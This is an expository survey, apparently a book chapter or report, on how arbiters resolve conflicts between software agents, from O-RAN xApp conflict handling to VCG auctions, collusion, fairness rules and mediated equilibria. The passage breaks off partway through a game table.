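Argumentation is useful when someone will have to defend the decision later. Suppose an agent wants to restart a slow server, and another objects that a rule bans restarts during business hours. A third replies that the rule exempts servers with a security fault, and that this server has one. Nobody challenges the third argument, so it defeats the objection and the arbiter allows the restart. The surviving arguments also explain the decision. Deciding which argument defeats which is the difficult part. If two arguments defeat each other, the arbiter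 may need a further rule to choose between them.

Constraint optimisation settles a dispute by searching for the plan with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the billing and forecasting agents both request a database at midnight. A clash carries a penalty of 10, moving billing to one o'clock carries 3, and moving forecasting to one o'clock carries 1. Leaving both at midnight totals 10, and moving both totals 14 because they clash again. Moving only forecasting gives the lowest total. In a distributed version, the agents search for this plan by exchanging messages, so no single program has to hold all the penalties. The number of combinations grows quickly with more agents and choices. An agent can also make the others move instead by overstating its own penalty for moving.

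### How the weights decide the result

A method's result can depend heavily on its settings. For example, a radio cell might run at low, medium or high power. The coverage agent scores these options 0, 0.7 and 1, and the energy agent scores them 1, 0.6 and 0.

Under priority, the cell runs at high power if coverage ranks first and at low power if energy does. It never runs at medium power, although both agents score that option fairly high. Under weighted utilities, the arbiter multiplies each agent's score by its weight, *w* for coverage and 1 − *w* for energy, and adds the results.

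| Power | Total if *w* = 0.3 | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | **0.70** | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 0.63 | **0.65** | 0.67 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.50 | **0.70** |

Each of the three weights produces a different winner. Medium power wins only if *w* is between about 0.36 and 0.67. The cell and the agents are the same in every column, so whoever sets the weights effectively decides the outcome, perhaps months before the dispute.

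The scores also need a common scale. If the energy agent's designer used a scale from 0 to 2, the agent's scores would double, and low power would beat medium power by 1.00 to 0.95 at equal weights. Requiring every agent to score from 0 to 1 prevents this, but an agent can still understate the value of a compromise. If the energy agent scored medium power at 0.2 instead of 0.6, medium power's total at equal weights would fall to 0.45, below both alternatives.

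Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, found the same dependence in a more detailed simulation. One program requested a transmission power of 0.01 watts to save energy, and another requested 40 watts to improve coverage and throughput. The arbiter chose among 21 settings ranging from one request to the other. It scored each setting by the total throughput of seven cells in Mbps, minus an energy weight multiplied by the power in watts. The best setting was about 0.8 watts with a weight of 0.1, about 0.2 watts with a weight of 1, and the full energy-saving request of 0.01 watts with a weight of 5. Even when energy counted for very little, the best setting was far below 40 watts, partly because a stronger signal interferes with neighbouring cells.

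### Bargaining over a power grid

Weighted utilities require agents to reveal how much they value each option, which rival owners may want to keep private. In a negotiation, agents can make offers without giving their reasons. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* compares three ways to organise negotiation on a simulated power grid. Two agents running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed about how to run the grid for one hour. The cost agent wanted to run diesel generators at 0.6 megawatts (MW) and draw 0.34 MW from batteries because grid power was expensive. The resilience agent wanted to build up reserves by saving fuel and charging the batteries at 0.34 MW.

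In bilateral negotiation, the agents exchanged offers directly. In structured mediation, a third agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises, but the two agents kept control of their own positions. In procedural deconfliction, a fixed formula replaced the third agent.

The formula averages the proposals and gives more weight to agents that have moved toward the last compromise. An agent's weight is the distance from its opening proposal to that compromise, divided by the distance from its current proposal to it. An agent that started 4 units away and is now 2 away has a weight of 2, and one that hasn't moved has a weight of 1. This rewards flexibility but also inflated opening demands, because a more distant start increases the weight of every later offer. Agents in the experiment were told to open with their true best option, so it didn't test whether they would exploit this.

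The table gives average scores over 20 trials, where 1 is an agent's best possible outcome and 0 its worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Structured mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Procedural deconfliction | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat splitting the difference, which doesn't allow one resource to be traded for another. The cost agent put more weight on the batteries than on the diesel, so it gave up most of the diesel and kept a modest amount of battery power.

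Bilateral negotiation reached outcomes that neither agent could improve without hurting the other, but its results varied most from trial to trial. According to the study, more structure made outcomes more consistent and fairer but somewhat less efficient. The averages don't show the gain in fairness, since the gap between the two agents' scores is 0.07 for both bilateral negotiation and procedural deconfliction, and 0.12 for structured mediation. Bilateral negotiation may have favoured different agents in different trials, which an average would hide.

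In one randomly chosen trial of each method, direct talks took five rounds and mediated talks took nine. The procedural trial reached its limit of ten rounds without agreement, because the resilience agent kept reducing its willingness to compromise and would not let the batteries discharge. The system then used the formula's latest average as the result. An agent that expects such a default to favor it has less reason to concede, so the default needs as much thought as the negotiation. The experiment covered only two agents, one hour and one model, so it can't show which method would work best elsewhere.

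### A conflict in an open radio network

Open radio access networks let an operator combine equipment and software from different vendors. Small control programs called xApps run on a shared controller and adjust the network every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Because different companies may write the xApps, the O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, gives the controller a form of arbiter called a conflict mitigation function.

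The Alliance distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, apps want different values for the same setting. In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that affect the same part of the network or the same measure of performance. An implicit conflict comes from a dependency that isn't obvious from the settings or goals.

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested such a function on a small 5G network that sent real radio signals to three phones. The network had a slice A for priority users and a slice B for everyone else. Every ten seconds, two apps calculated how much capacity each slice should get. One app always split it equally. The other gave slice A the following share:

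share of A = ½ × (phones on A ÷ all phones + 1 ÷ number of slices)

With one phone on each slice, the formula gave 50%, which matched the other app's request. When a third phone joined slice A, the formula gave (2/3 + 1/2) ÷ 2, or about 58%, while the other app still requested 50%. The apps now conflicted, although nobody had changed either one.

The controller received all control messages before they reached the base station, and its detector compared the active ones. When the detector found two messages about the same slice, it sent them to a resolver, which always rejected the one from the app requesting an equal split.

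Sultana and colleagues ran the test ten times with this function and ten times without it. With the function, the typical variation in a phone's download speed, measured as a standard deviation, fell from 2.96 to 0.65 Mbps. The average speed rose from 14.2 to 15.1 Mbps, a small change given that averages in the runs with the function ranged from 10.7 to 17.6 Mbps. Fixed priority clearly reduced the swings, but the resolver always favored the same app, so switching the other one off would probably have worked just as well.

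### Classifying the conflict

The detector in that test only had to identify two messages about the same setting. Many conflicts become visible only when performance drops, and the controller then has to find the cause. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes a rule for doing so. The controller starts with a performance measure that missed its target and the setting an app changed most recently. It then looks up which settings affect the measure, which apps are responsible for the measure, and which apps control the changed setting.

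Suppose the measure is the rate of dropped calls, for which a handover app is responsible. This app manages how phones move from one cell to the next. The rule works as follows:

1. If the app that made the change is the only one responsible for the measure, there is no conflict.
2. If the tables link the setting to the measure, and a responsible app also controls that setting, the conflict is direct. This would be the case if a coverage app had changed transmission power, which the handover app controls too.
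3. If the tables link the two but no responsible app controls the setting, the conflict is indirect. This would be the case if the coverage app had changed the antenna's tilt.
4. If the tables contain no link, the rule checks a list of unassigned settings. It returns "implicit" if the setting is on the list and "no conflict" if it isn't.

Wadud and colleagues also trained neural networks to do this faster, because a large network may have thousands of settings. In a simulation based on central Dublin, the rule took 0.41 milliseconds per case and the neural networks took about 0.12. Both times are well below the controller's shortest interval of 10 milliseconds, so the gain would matter only in much larger systems.

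Their accuracy figures measure how often a neural network agrees with the rule, because the rule supplied the correct answers. Even a score of 100% therefore doesn't show that the network found every real conflict. High accuracy was also easy to reach because most entries contained no conflict. In one synthetic test with ten apps, a network was right 97% of the time but scored only 67% on macro F1, a measure that counts each category equally, however rare. Adding artificial examples of the rare categories to the training data raised that score to 99.8%.

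### Deciding whether to intervene

Some conflicts pass without doing harm, so an arbiter may do better to wait. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, simulated 13 base stations and 117 phones. A coverage app requested more transmission power while an energy app requested less. The arbiter predicted the weakest phone signal if both changes went ahead, with a margin of ±3.36 decibels, which had covered 95% of earlier prediction errors.

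The arbiter let both changes through if it predicted that the signal would stay above the required minimum even in the worse case. It reduced or blocked the power cut if the signal would miss the minimum even in the better case. If the signal would stay above the minimum only in the better case, the arbiter delayed the cut and checked again half a second later, for at most two cycles.

| Policy | Throughput | Energy used by the radios | Decisions with the signal below the minimum |
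|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 Mbps | 4,513 joules | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority for coverage | 76.8 Mbps | 4,426 joules | 78.5% |
| Tolerate, defer or intervene | 80.2 Mbps | 4,396 joules | 58.2% |

In one run, the arbiter intervened fully in 280 of 400 conflicts, 30% fewer than under fixed priority. It deferred another 101 and left only 19 untouched. The signal was still too weak in more than half of the decisions. It's unclear why coverage improved so much, since fixed priority blocked every conflicting power cut and the new method let some through. Wadud and colleagues credit the way the method manages each intervention, but they don't explain this result in detail.

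An arbiter can also decide which apps may run instead of judging each action. Cinemre and colleagues trained a scheduler to do this based on traffic and user speed. When it could choose only between the two conflicting apps, it did better than letting both run freely, but worse than running either one alone. It did best when it could also replace either app with a simple equal division of power or capacity. Having this safe, simple alternative apparently helped more than switching between the original two.

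### Trying actions on a simulated copy

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a system that an arbiter can use to test actions before they take effect. This is the natural method for conflicts of effect, but it depends on the quality of the copy. Almohammedi and colleagues tested what happens when the copy stops matching the real network. Their arbiter tried all 21 power settings on the twin and picked the one with the best predicted score. They then gave the twin a value for the power of neighbouring cells that was wrong by up to 10 decibels, a factor of ten.

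At the largest error, and with an energy weight of 0.1, an arbiter that always relied on the twin's predictions scored 11.19 points below the best possible choice, with a total throughput of about 53 Mbps. A second arbiter compared each prediction with the result and kept a running average of the error. When the average passed a threshold, it returned to the best setting it had already observed in the live network. It scored 0.55 points below the best choice, with a total throughput of about 64 Mbps.

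This check adds little overhead and is probably worth including in any design that uses a twin. However, the test may overstate how well it works in practice. The "live" network was also a simulation, and its conditions stayed the same. The twin was perfectly accurate for the first ten steps, so the arbiter always had a good setting to return to. Almohammedi and colleagues also chose the threshold by comparing results on the same runs they used for the evaluation.

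A less demanding approach is to record each app's behaviour separately and predict how the apps will behave together. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) does this for an energy-saving app and an app that maximises throughput, both of which set the same capacity shares. The most recent command always applies, so an app that acts more often has more influence. If one app acts every 2 seconds and the other every 10, the method mixes their recorded behaviour with weights of 5/6 and 1/6.

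They compared the predictions with joint runs on Colosseum, a large radio network emulator. For throughput, the predicted and measured cumulative distributions were never more than 17 percentage points apart. For the capacity setting, the gap reached 45 points in one of three configurations. In that configuration, the energy-saving app acted more often but cut capacity in small steps and rarely reached the low levels predicted.

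Brach del Prever and colleagues warn that predictions may get worse when apps react strongly to each other, because an app's behaviour alone is then less useful for predicting how it will behave alongside others. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) notes a similar weakness in methods for screening apps before deployment, which rely on offline profiles and assumptions about how the operator will configure the network.

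### Why implicit conflicts remain hard

A lookup table can't include a link that nobody knows about. In an example from Wadud and colleagues, one app moves users from a crowded cell to neighbouring cells while an energy-saving app lowers those cells' transmission power. The moved users get a weak signal, and some lose their connection. If the tables don't link transmission power to the crowding measure, the classification rule appears to return "no conflict", because transmission power is already assigned to an app.

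An arbiter may notice something odd but be unable to tell whether a conflict caused it. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) ran a detector for 17 minutes on a 5G network with five phones. One app moved capacity among three slices, and another guaranteed one phone in each slice 40% of the whole cell's capacity. The detector logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts.

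The direct and indirect conflicts followed from the set-up. No slice could have more than 39% of the cell, so every guarantee of 40% broke a limit, and three such guarantees added up to 120%. Each logged round therefore produced three direct conflicts and one indirect conflict. The totals also depended on how often the app acted and how long the detector ignored repeats, so they don't show how common conflicts are in ordinary networks.

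The detector labelled a conflict implicit when a slice's share changed at least four times within a set period. But the app that moved capacity responded to traffic, so traffic that kept crossing one of its thresholds could cause the same pattern without a second app. Sinha and colleagues say they can't attribute the 11 cases to an interaction between apps. They also logged incompatible requests but did not measure whether users got worse service.

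Natanzi and Tang ran each of their radio agents alone before running both, and this kind of comparison could separate the two explanations. An operator could pause one app at a time and see whether the swings stop, but the network would lose that app's function during the test. Thorough testing could also take many runs, because twenty apps form 190 pairs, some conflicts may appear only when three apps run together, and Cinemre and colleagues' results suggest repeating each test under different traffic.

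Training data is scarce for similar reasons. Wadud and colleagues point out that most xApps aren't open source, that running several together doesn't always produce every type of conflict, and that operators limit experiments on live networks. So they created implicit conflicts artificially, by letting random changes to unassigned settings reduce performance. A classifier that recognises these may not recognise the hidden links in a real network. Their Dublin simulation didn't test this, because it contained only direct conflicts and cases without conflict.

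Janz and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by combining methods. In their slice example, fixed limits on delay and capacity would first rule out dangerous proposals. The system would then use weighted utilities to choose among the rest and a digital twin to test the candidates. After the change, it would measure the effect on the neighbouring slice. If service there had suffered, it would restore the last working configuration and alert an operator. This final check is the most likely to catch an interaction nobody has modelled, but only after some users have had worse service.

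## Dividing compute and other scarce resources

Agents that compete for a scarce resource have a reason to exaggerate how much they need it. An arbiter can use a payment rule that makes honest reports worthwhile, or a fairness rule that doesn't require agents to report how much they value the resource.

### Four slots and three agents

Suppose a cluster has four identical processor slots free for the next hour, and three agents with different owners want them. The table shows what each additional slot is worth to each owner, in dollars.

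| Agent | First slot | Second slot | Third slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 9 | 6 | – |
| Testing | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Support | 7 | 4 | – |

If the arbiter serves support first, then testing, then research, support and testing take two slots each and research gets nothing. Welfare is 7 + 4 + 8 + 5 = 24. The best division serves the four highest values, which gives research two slots and the others one each, and raises welfare to 30. Fixed priority falls a fifth short of that because it meets support's second need, worth 4, before research's first, worth 9.

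The arbiter has to ask each agent what the slots are worth to it to find the best division. But if slots are free, the testing agent can claim that each of its three slots is worth 20 and take them all.

### Charging agents for what they displace

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG) charges each agent for the value that the others lose because it takes part. The arbiter collects a bid for each slot an agent wants and chooses the division with the highest total bids. Each agent then pays the difference between the value the others would have received without it and the value they actually receive.

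| Agent | Slots won | Others' total without it | Others' total with it | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 | 24 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Testing | 1 | 26 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| Support | 1 | 28 | 23 | 5 | 2 |

Without the research agent, the other two agents would fill the four slots with needs worth 8, 7, 5 and 4, or 24 in total. With it, they get only the 8 and the 7, or 15 in total, so the research agent pays the difference of 9. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give a shortcut for identical units, in which an agent that wins *K* units pays the sum of the *K* highest rejected bids from its competitors. The research agent wins two slots, and the two highest rejected bids from the others are 5 and 4, which also add up to 9.

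Testing's position shows why honesty is the best policy under this rule. Its payment is 26 minus what the others receive, so its net gain is:

value of its own slots + value of the others' slots − 26

Testing can't change the 26, because the arbiter calculates it from the other agents' bids alone. The rest of the formula is total welfare, which the arbiter is already trying to maximise. If testing reports its true values, the arbiter maximises testing's net gain along with welfare.

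If testing reports honestly, its net gain is 8 + 22 − 26 = 4. If it bids 6.50 for a second slot, it takes that slot from research, but its net gain falls to 13 + 16 − 26 = 3. If it lowers all its bids below 4, support's second request wins instead and testing gains nothing. The argument holds whatever the others bid, so agents don't need to guess what their rivals will do.

Ausubel and Milgrom also present a proof that, under mild assumptions about the range of possible values, VCG is the only rule that always picks the best division, makes honest bidding each agent's best response to any bids by the others, and neither charges nor pays losing agents. An arbiter can add constraints, such as a limit on one owner's share, and honest bidding remains the best response.

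Even so, they found practical uses rare, mainly because the seller can earn little or no revenue. Low revenue probably matters less when an arbiter is sharing out a company's own processors than when a firm is renting them out. Agents also have to trust the arbiter to calculate payments honestly, since they can't see each other's bids.

### One price for everyone

VCG charges support 5 and testing 4 for the same kind of slot, which may be hard to explain to support's owner. A simpler rule gives the slots to the highest bids and charges the highest losing bid for each slot. With honest bids, that price is 5, so research pays 10 for its two slots and the other winners pay 5 each.

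But testing's own losing bid sets the price. If testing doesn't bid for a second slot, the highest losing bid is support's 4. Testing still wins one slot but pays only 4 for it, so its net gain rises from 3 to 4. The division stays the same, so the arbiter has no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

Hidden demand can also change the division. Suppose testing bids only for its first slot. If research bids honestly, it wins two slots at 4 each and gains 7. If research also bids for only one slot, there are four bids for four slots, so the price is zero unless the arbiter sets a minimum. At a price of zero, research gains 9. This outcome is an equilibrium, but research's second slot, worth 6 to research, goes to support, which values it at 4, and welfare falls to 28.

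*Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel and Cramton, 2002) describes the same incentive in auctions for treasury bonds, radio spectrum and electricity. A large bidder asks for fewer units to pay less for those it wins, and sometimes loses units to smaller bidders that value them less. In a later version, Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) showed that this makes uniform pricing inefficient in all but special cases, and that the same is true when winners pay their own bids.

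An arbiter that knows demand well could post a price instead of collecting bids. At a price of 5.50, research buys two slots and the others buy one each, which is the best division. No agent can move the price, so none gains by hiding demand. But at 6.50 the arbiter sells only three slots, and welfare falls to 24. At 4.50 the agents request five slots, and welfare is 28, 29 or 30, depending on whose request the arbiter refuses.

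### Agents that bid together

Under VCG, no agent can gain by lying on its own, but agents can still gain by coordinating their lies. Support's rejected bid of 4 determines what testing pays, and testing's rejected bid of 5 determines what support pays. If both withhold their losing bids, the arbiter receives four bids for four slots. No agent displaces another, so every payment falls to zero, including research's. Testing and support keep the same slots and save 9 between them.

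This agreement is easy to keep because neither agent loses anything by withholding its losing bids or gains anything by going back on the deal. Welfare stays at 30, but the arbiter's revenue falls from 18 to zero. The submitted bids also cover only four slots when the agents want seven, which could mislead an operator deciding whether to buy more processors.

*Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) studies auctions where each bidder wants one unit and groups of bidders collude by sharing information, exchanging items and splitting the money. Under VCG, a group never wins more units by colluding. Its members bid either their true value or zero, and outsiders also benefit from lower prices. Welfare can fall, because a member may give up a unit to an outsider that values it less.

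Collusion probably does little harm unless the colluding group is large. When bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, adding one honest bidder for each colluder makes expected welfare at least as high as the best the original bidders could have reached.

A posted price gives colluding agents a reason to ask for too much. At a price of 4.50, support could request a second slot, worth only 4 to it, and pass it to testing, which values it at 5. When slots are short, this improves the pair's chances at research's expense.

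Kudva and colleagues propose a posted price that uses a classifier to predict which bidders are colluding. The arbiter sets a single price from the bids of those classified as honest, so that no winner's bid can affect the price. It serves those bidders first, then offers anything left to the suspected colluders at the same price. Honest bidders have no reason to lie even if the classifier makes mistakes, and if it makes none, neither do the colluders.

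The analysis favours leniency, because missing a colluder does less damage than accusing an honest bidder. The method suits auctions that repeat often enough to provide data for the classifier.

No payment rule can remove the problem entirely. In *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, Green and Laffont (1979) proved that when a group is deciding whether to go ahead with a shared project, a rule that always makes the best decision and gives no individual a reason to lie can't also be proof against lying by coalitions of a given size, even if that size is two.

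If the arbiter knows who is colluding, it can treat the group as one agent. Testing and support would then pay nothing even if they bid honestly, because research has no rejected bid. The arbiter would learn the true demand, and research would still pay 9. Green and Laffont also found that small groups become very unlikely to gain much per member as the population grows, but this is little help in a cluster with three bidders.

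An owner can even collude with itself by bidding under several names. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one bidder will pay $2 billion for a pair of spectrum licences but nothing for one alone. A rival values each licence at $0.5 billion, so it should lose. But if the rival enters under two names and each bids $2 billion for one licence, it wins both and pays nothing. If either name were removed, the highest total value among the remaining bids would still be $2 billion, so under the formula neither name displaces any value.

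This trick works only if some bidder values units more together than separately. The four-slot example has no such bidder, but a training job that needs eight processors at once would be one. Starting another agent is usually easy, so an arbiter using VCG should check which owner each bid comes from.

### Dividing without money

Charging agents for resources makes little sense when they all have the same owner, and when they have different owners, some may object to selling priority to the richest. In either case, the arbiter can aim for fair shares instead.

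Max-min fairness makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The arbiter increases every agent's share at the same rate. Once an agent has everything it requested, its share stops growing, and the other shares keep growing until the resource runs out. If agents request 2, 5 and 6 hours of the 10 available, they get 2, 4 and 4.

In the four-slot example, each agent gets one slot and the arbiter draws lots for the fourth. Welfare is 30 if research wins the draw, 29 if testing does and 28 if support does. The average is 29, although the arbiter never asked the agents what a slot was worth. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "price of fairness" for the welfare lost by choosing a fair division over the best one. Here that loss averages 1, but it would average 37 if research's two slots were worth 60 each.

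An agent gains nothing by requesting more than it can use. But an agent with even a slight use for more has no reason to hold back, so the testing agent will request a third slot that is worth only 1 to it. An owner can also get a larger share by running more agents, unless the arbiter counts shares by owner.

Jobs often need several resources at once. Suppose a cluster has 18 processors and 54 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each testing job needs 1 processor and 6 GB, and each research job needs 3 processors and 3 GB. A testing job uses about 6% of the processors but 11% of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. A research job's dominant resource is processors, since it uses about 17% of them and 6% of the memory.

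Dominant resource fairness applies max-min fairness to each agent's share of its dominant resource. Here the arbiter can run six testing jobs and four research jobs at once, which gives testing two-thirds of the memory and research two-thirds of the processors. Together, the jobs use all 18 processors. Splitting each resource in half would allow only four testing jobs and three research jobs at once.

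The rule also discourages false claims when jobs need resources in fixed proportions. If testing claims that each job needs 2 processors, its allocation drops from six jobs to four and a half. But the rule doesn't account for a job's value, so an urgent repair and an optional test count equally if they use the same resources.

### What no payment rule can do

In the four-slot example, VCG leaves the arbiter with 18. If the agents' owners jointly own the cluster, they may want that money back. Refunding a third to each owner would give agents a reason to bid dishonestly. For example, Testing could raise its losing second bid from 5 to 5.90, which would increase the total collected to 19.80 and its own refund from 6 to 6.60.

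This is an instance of the Green-Laffont limit, which Green and Laffont credit to Hurwicz and Walker as well as to their own earlier work. No rule can always choose the outcome with the highest welfare, make honest reporting each agent's best choice whatever the others report, and have payments always sum to zero. The proofs cover several settings with a broad range of possible values. The limit rules out refunding all the money for every possible set of bids, but it allows refunding part of the money or giving it to an outsider.

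*Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2013) studies how to refund as much of the VCG payments as possible. In one method, the arbiter finds, for each agent, the lowest total VCG could have collected across all the bids that agent could have made. It then refunds the agent that amount divided by the number of agents. The refund depends only on the others' bids, so an agent can't increase it by lying.

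For the four slots, this method returns 0.33 each to research and support and nothing to testing. That is less than 4% of the money paid, because removing one of three bidders leaves little competition. Guo and colleagues note that the method can return a large part of the payments in other settings, such as single-item auctions.

A different limit applies when one agent already holds a slot and another wants to buy it. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers one seller, one buyer and one item. Each side knows only the value it places on the item itself. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within its own range, which overlaps the other's.

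Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule can then meet all of these conditions without outside money:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.
- Honesty is an equilibrium.
- Neither side, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.

The second condition is weaker than the one in the Green-Laffont limit, because it requires honesty to be the best strategy only when the other side is honest too. Relaxing the conditions further therefore helps less here.

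If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a perfect rule needs a subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals the entire average gain from trade. Without a subsidy, the best rule allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This blocks about 44% of worthwhile trades but keeps 84% of the total gain, because the blocked trades are the least valuable.

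Simple bargaining can do equally well. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, a seller who values the item at 0.40 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer who values it at 0.60 offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 0.20 in total.

The limit doesn't apply when an arbiter hands out its own slots, because there is no seller with a private value. It also requires that values can fall anywhere in their ranges. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Outside such cases, some useful trades are likely to fail when owners resell reservations, so an arbiter can't rely on resale to correct a poor initial division.

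### When services depend on one another

Many agents need a chain of services rather than identical slots. A traffic alert might depend on a camera feed, a nearby processor and a model in the cloud, each with its own limit. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* identifies which dependencies still allow exact and truthful pricing.

The test starts with a list, for each component, of the final services that rely on it. Dependencies are laminar if, for any two components, one list contains the other or the lists have nothing in common. Tree-shaped networks meet this condition, as do networks built by joining components in series or in parallel. If dependencies are laminar and each task needs one service, the arbiter can find the best division by accepting the highest bids first, as far as capacity allows. VCG payments then make truthful bidding each bidder's best strategy.

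Accepting the highest bid first is no longer guaranteed to maximize total value if even two components serve overlapping sets of services and neither set contains the other. Suppose two components can each handle one job. Service 1 needs the first component, service 3 needs the second, and service 2 needs both. Services 1, 2 and 3 bid 7, 10 and 6. Accepting service 2's bid of 10 blocks the other two, which are worth 13 together.

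The agent that wants service 1 can now gain by lying. If it bids 11, it wins, and so does the bid for service 3. Under the VCG formula, it pays 10 − 6 = 4 for a service it values at 7. Finding the optimal division would remove this incentive to lie, but no known method finds it quickly for every large, complex network.

The study tested these predictions in 32,020 simulation runs. Accepting bids from highest to lowest missed the best division in 14.7% of rounds under heavy load in a network of eight components with one crossing. It never missed the best division in the laminar networks. The worst of 2,000 rounds still reached 95.3% of the best value. Since most rounds lost nothing and none lost more than 4.7%, the average loss was below 0.7%.

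The crossing had a more serious effect on honesty. In 13 of the 20 combinations of agent numbers and capacity tested, it let an agent gain by misreporting. These were the same 13 in which the simple rule missed the best division. With laminar dependencies and VCG payments, no agent could gain by misreporting in any of the 20.

The truthfulness comes from VCG, not from markets in general. The study also tested a market that adjusted prices for 15 steps and then rationed what was left according to the gains agents reported. Even on a tree-shaped network, agents could manipulate this market in 12 of the 20 combinations, usually by overstating their values by 10–30%.

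The proposed remedy is an integrator, an intermediary that takes over the tangled components and sells their combined output as one service. It offers only as much as it can always deliver, so buyers no longer encounter the crossing. In the crossed network, the integrator eliminated the missed divisions, but the system admitted about 18 fewer units of work per round, a 19% drop. Median delay fell by 17%, mostly because the system handled less work. An extra 31–41 milliseconds of translation time at the integrator would cancel that reduction in delay.

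The integrator reduced welfare by about 3% of the study's benchmark when prices could change freely between rounds, but produced a small gain with price smoothing. Without smoothing, it seems to have reduced welfare more than the crossing did. An operator that trusts its agents could leave the crossing in place, while one that expects them to lie has more reason to use an integrator. The integrator is also more worthwhile if all its components serve the same final services. In that case, the system admitted about 13 more units of work per round than without one.

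Simple posted prices were often competitive. The study compared three network shapes, each with and without an integrator. Under heavy load, a posted price that adjusted to demand each round beat the market in four of the six cases, by up to 3.9% of the benchmark. The market did better in the other two cases and in all six under medium load. These comparisons assume agents report their values honestly to the market, whereas posted prices don't require them to report values.

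Fixed posted prices did about as well as the market under heavy load. They did worse when the operator had set the price for a different load, so they suit steady or predictable demand. All of these results come from simulated buyers with integrators that never acted in their own interest.

### Budgets, wealth and repeated rounds

VCG also assumes that agents can pay what it charges. In the four-slot example, research owes 9. If it has only 6 and the arbiter disqualifies agents that can't pay, research does better by hiding its second need. It then wins one slot for 4, and the other goes to testing. VCG is no longer truthful for research, and welfare is 29 instead of 30.

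A shared limit can also create a crossing in an otherwise simple network. *Agentic Service Markets* tested a cap on the combined use of two services in different domains. With this cap on a tree-shaped network, the simple rule missed the best division in 14.4% of rounds. Giving each domain its own cap fixed this, but the system admitted about ten fewer units of work per round when demand was spread evenly.

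Many operators would probably use internal credits instead of money. If credits expire after each round, an agent loses nothing by spending them, so it will bid as much as it can. Agents have a reason to bid carefully only if they can save credits or exchange them for something their owners want.

When agents pay with real money, bids reflect wealth as well as need. Suppose support's owner can afford to bid only half of what its slots are worth, so it offers 3.50 and 2. The arbiter gives two slots each to research and testing, and support gets none. Welfare, measured by what the slots are worth to the owners, is 28 instead of 30, but the arbiter can't detect this loss from the bids.

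Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Agents then bid for processing time, data or priority on their users' behalf. The aim is to pass Dworkin's "envy test", which requires that no user prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. VCG fails this test in the four-slot example even if everyone starts with equal funds, because support would rather have testing's slot for 4 than its own for 5. A uniform price passes when bids are honest, but it gives agents a reason to hide demand.

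Equal budgets don't make agents equally capable. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and a more capable agent may also get more out of the same processor time. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, need another way to take part.

The truthfulness guarantees cover only a single round, and bidding honestly in one round can leave an agent worse off in the next. If the research agent bids 9 today and the arbiter responds by setting it a minimum price of 8 tomorrow, the agent would have done better to bid less today. Credits that carry over can also discourage honest bidding, because an agent may save them for an hour when it expects less competition. When a posted price follows demand, a large buyer may delay work until the price falls.

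Repetition also makes collusion easier, since agents can take turns winning and punish partners that break an agreement. An arbiter can remove one reason to underbid by never using an agent's own past bids to set its future prices. It could use other agents' bids instead, but two agents working together could still lower each other's prices.

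## Making it worthwhile for agents to delegate to an arbiter

An arbiter that controls the processors can make agents bid for them, because an agent that refuses gets nothing. When agents belong to different companies and can act without the arbiter, delegating to it has to be worthwhile for them.

*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies an arbiter of this kind, which it calls a mediator. The mediator is a third party that acts for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan fixed in advance. It can't punish agents or stop them from acting for themselves. In the formal description given in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021), each agent submits an action and a yes-or-no choice about delegating. The mediator sees all the submissions and may replace the actions of agents that delegated,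 but must leave the others unchanged. Its influence comes from being able to act differently depending on who has delegated.

### Two agents on one network link

Suppose two agents, A and B, have different owners and share a network link. Each can limit its traffic (cooperate) or send as much as it can (defect). An agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The table shows A's payoff first.

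| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
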